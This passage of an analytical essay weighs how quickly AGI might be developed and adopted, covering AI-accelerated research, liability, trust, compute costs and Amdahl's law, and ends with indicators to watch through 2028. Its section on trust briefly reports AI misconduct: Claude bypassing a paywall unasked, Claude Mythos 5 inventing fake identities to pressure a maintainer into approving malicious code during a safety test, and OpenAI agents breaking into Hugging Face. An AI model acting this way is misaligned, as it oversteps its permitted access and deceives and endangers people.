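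The tests also used weaker models than the ones behind the recent acceleration. Anthropic finished training those between July and October, and outsiders could not test them. Staff said the newest one had doubled their productivity again, so test results for models from the summer may already be out of date.

OpenAI's account of its own models, reported in Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), suggests that AI has begun to help develop research ideas. Researchers who worked on the first stage of training for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, and one said that an idea had only begun to work well after the agent suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later stages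 of training still credited people with all the ideas they named.

AI can speed up its own development before most of the economy has adopted it, and at Anthropic it probably has. This seriously weakens the argument that slow adoption will delay the creation of AGI. But nobody has yet shown that AI can keep research accelerating unless people supply most of the ideas, and research still depends heavily on computing power. In the calculation Cotra uses, if computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, ten times as much labour yields only about three times as much research (√10 ≈ 3.2), and a hundred times as much labour yields ten times as much research.

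Computing power also costs money, so research still depends partly on adoption. An AI company can improve its next model even if no hospital uses the current one, but it needs customers, or investors who expect customers, to pay for the chips. If its sales stalled, its research could slow too, however good its agents were.

### Whether AGI would spread faster than earlier technologies

Employers who adopt AGI could avoid most of the reorganisation that delayed the gains from electricity. A factory owner who bought an electric motor still had to work out how to use it well. An experienced accountant who joins a company reads the files, asks colleagues how things work, and knows the unwritten rules after a few months, so the employer does not have to redesign the accounts department. AGI should be able to do the same, because learning a new workplace is part of cognitive work. An employer could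 therefore give it an existing job, with the same manager and software.

A firm that hires a thousand people has to train each of them, but if one copy of an AGI learned how the firm worked, the firm could give that knowledge to every other copy. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have to learn unwritten knowledge separately in each company. That would still take time, but each company would have to go through it only once. This is the strongest reason to think that AGI would spread faster than earlier general-purpose technologies, and Dwarkesh Patel relies on a version of it when he predicts that companies will take on AGI more easily than they hire people.

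Today's AI can only occasionally replace a worker in this way. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete whole freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web applications, to a standard a client would accept. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. If the odds of success kept growing at that rate, AI would complete 80% of the projects by about September 2027. Two results are a poor basis for this forecast, and the remaining projects are probably harder.

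Freelance projects are also the easiest kind of job to hand over, because the client has already written down what is needed and the freelancer does not have to know the company. An AI that passed this test might still struggle in a permanent job, where much of the work is finding out what needs doing.

Some people who work with the best agents already prefer them to a human assistant. In a small OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather have the latest internal model than a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024. Use has grown accordingly. By October, each researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent labour every calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. Few organisations have adopted anything so quickly, but OpenAI's staff were unusually well prepared to do so. The agents have not replaced the researchers, some of whom complained that agents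 lack research judgement and produce "AI slop" that someone has to review closely.

#### Law and liability

Many jobs require a person who can lose a licence or be sued, and even a competent AGI would not remove that requirement. The rules that slow AI in medicine would still apply, and someone would still have to sign audits and certify that bridges are safe. An employer could assign the work to AGI and keep one professional to approve it, but that person's reviews could then limit how fast the work gets done.

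These rules cover only part of the economy, and governments can change them. A country that let AI certify its own work might gain a large cost advantage over one that did not. But legislators tend to act slowly, and an accident could make them tighten the rules instead.

#### Trust

Employees need access to email, accounts and customer records, but giving an AI the same access is risky if it sometimes ignores the limits of its task. Bot Mutiny mentions that Claude bypassed a paywall during a statistics project to get vote counts from the state of Georgia, although nobody had asked it to. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 invented fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code.

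People also break rules, but a thousand copies of one AI might all have the same weaknesses, unlike a company's employees. The copying that makes AGI cheap to train would then make its mistakes harder to contain, and a careful employer might want to watch a few copies for months before using more. Such caution takes staff time even at an AI company. OpenAI's safety work grew significantly faster after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Its researchers spent 77% more working weeks on safety and alignment in September than in January.

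Customers could quickly come to trust AI with work they can easily check, such as translating a manual or building a website. Trust would probably grow more slowly where a mistake may not appear for years, as in designing a pension scheme.

#### Physical work

Many jobs mix cognitive and physical work, and AGI alone could do only the cognitive part. A laboratory scientist, for example, thinks about experiments and also carries them out. AGI could help less experienced people by guiding them through physical tasks, but replacing them would take robots. Manufacturers would have to build those robots in large numbers, so this part of the transition would look more like the spread of the car than that of ChatGPT.

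#### Computing capacity

Software costs almost nothing to copy, but every working copy of an AI needs chips and electricity. At OpenAI's customer prices, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October. Dividing this by 5.7 working days of agent labour gives about $420 per working day, or $105,000 for a year of 250 working days. This estimate is rough because the $2,400 and the 5.7 days may not describe the same typical researcher, and OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its prices.

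If AGI cost the same to run, the $100 billion a year that the leading AI companies were earning in July would pay for fewer than a million full-time agents. Doing the work of 100 million people would require more than 100 times as much capacity. If capacity quadrupled every year, reaching that level would take between three and four years (log₄ 100 ≈ 3.3).

Better software could shorten this wait by letting each chip do more, and prices have been falling. AGI might also work faster than a person, so an agent could do several days of human work in one day. But the first AGI could be unusually expensive. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition allows AGI to cost up to five times as much as human labour, and few employers would pay that if they could hire a person instead. AGI could therefore meet the definition while still being too expensive for most of the work it could do.

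#### Work that people keep

People may keep doing some jobs because customers or voters want them to. Parents may want a person to look after their children, and most people would probably object to an AI judge even if its rulings were better. Company owners will presumably want to decide their company's purpose. These tasks may take up only a small share of working hours, but they can still have a large effect on the overall pace.

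### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Suppose a company takes 100 days to bring a new product to market. It spends 80 of them on design, analysis and paperwork, and 20 waiting for safety tests and approvals. If AGI makes the first part 100 times faster and leaves the second unchanged, the whole process takes 20.8 days (80/100 + 20), which is about 4.8 times faster. Even if the first part took no time at all, the process would be only five times faster.

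Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a share p of a process does not change and the rest runs k times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (p + (1 − p)/k)

The table shows the result when k is 100.

| Share of the process that does not change | Speed-up of the whole process |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 20% | 4.8 times |
| 5% | 17 times |
| 1% | 50 times |

People who expect a slow transition can point to the first two rows, because AI might become vastly better at most tasks without changing the overall pace nearly as much. The last two rows support a faster transition, since the result depends heavily on whether the unchanged share is 20% or 1%, and that share can change.

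Once AI has sped up everything else, companies also have a much stronger reason to shorten the steps that are still slow. In the example, cutting ten days of waiting would have shortened the original process by 10%. After automation, the same cut shortens the process by almost half, from 20.8 days to 10.8, and raises the total speed-up to about 9.3 times. The company might simulate some of the safety tests or run the tests in parallel. It might also drop an approval that existed only to catch human mistakes in the paperwork.

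But this reply weakens the argument that firms would not have to reorganise. A company that only gives AGI its existing jobs gets the 4.8-fold speed-up. To get much more, it has to redesign the process, often together with regulators and suppliers, as factory owners had to replace their buildings to get the most from electric motors. Unlike a motor, AGI could help plan the new process, but the other parties would still have to agree to it. AI might therefore bring large early gains in existing jobs, followed by larger but slower gains from reorganisation.

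Bottlenecks also limit the speed of each project more than the number of projects a company can run. If a clinical trial takes ten years, AGI can't deliver the results in one, but it could help design ten times as many promising drugs, and all of them could go through trials at once if there were enough patients and doctors. The first new drugs would arrive no sooner, but many would arrive together, so there would be very little measurable progress until the trials finished.

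Programming offers some evidence on how rigid bottlenecks are. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each produced eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, calculated that if the new code was as good as the old, agents must have more than doubled what each researcher achieved. One reader of his analysis pointed out that if coding had taken half of people's time and the rest of their work was a strict bottleneck, they could not have made good use of more than twice as much code. So either the bottleneck was not strict or much of the extra code was less valuable.

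Both probably happened. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Another reader described testing many more product ideas than before and finding good ones about as often. Each test took less work, so this person benefited, but much less than the amount of code would suggest.

### What to look for by the end of 2028

Several measures could show within two years whether AI is escaping the usual delays. The thresholds below are rough, and results between them would be inconclusive.

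| Measure | Result that would favour a fast transition | Result that would favour a slow one |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress at AI companies, as outside evaluators estimate it | At least three times the pace of 2024–2025, and still rising | No more than twice that pace, with no further acceleration |
| Inventing a training method in Epoch AI's test | AI matches a human method it has never seen | AI achieves less than half of the gain |
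| Main ideas behind new models | Researchers credit AI with most of them | Researchers still credit people with most of them |
| Whole projects in the Remote Labor Index | AI completes more than 80% | AI completes less than half |
| Use in ordinary companies | Firms give AI entire jobs, and output per worker rises within about a year | Firms use AI for separate tasks and gain little until they reorganise |
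| Responsibility for mistakes | Insurers cover unsupervised AI in professional work | A named person still has to check and approve it |
| Price of a day's work by an agent | It falls quickly while use grows | It stays high, or companies ration access |

The first three rows concern the creation of AGI and the others mostly concern its adoption, so the two groups could easily support different conclusions. The fifth row is the most useful for judging adoption, because a firm can buy a great deal of AI without producing more. It is also the slowest to measure, since researchers would need to follow firms for a year or more and compare them with similar firms that did not hand over whole jobs to AI.

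A deliberate slowdown would make the first row harder to interpret. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei urged AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". If they did, progress would be slower because people had chosen to hold AI back, and it would be little evidence of how fast AI could have improved itself.
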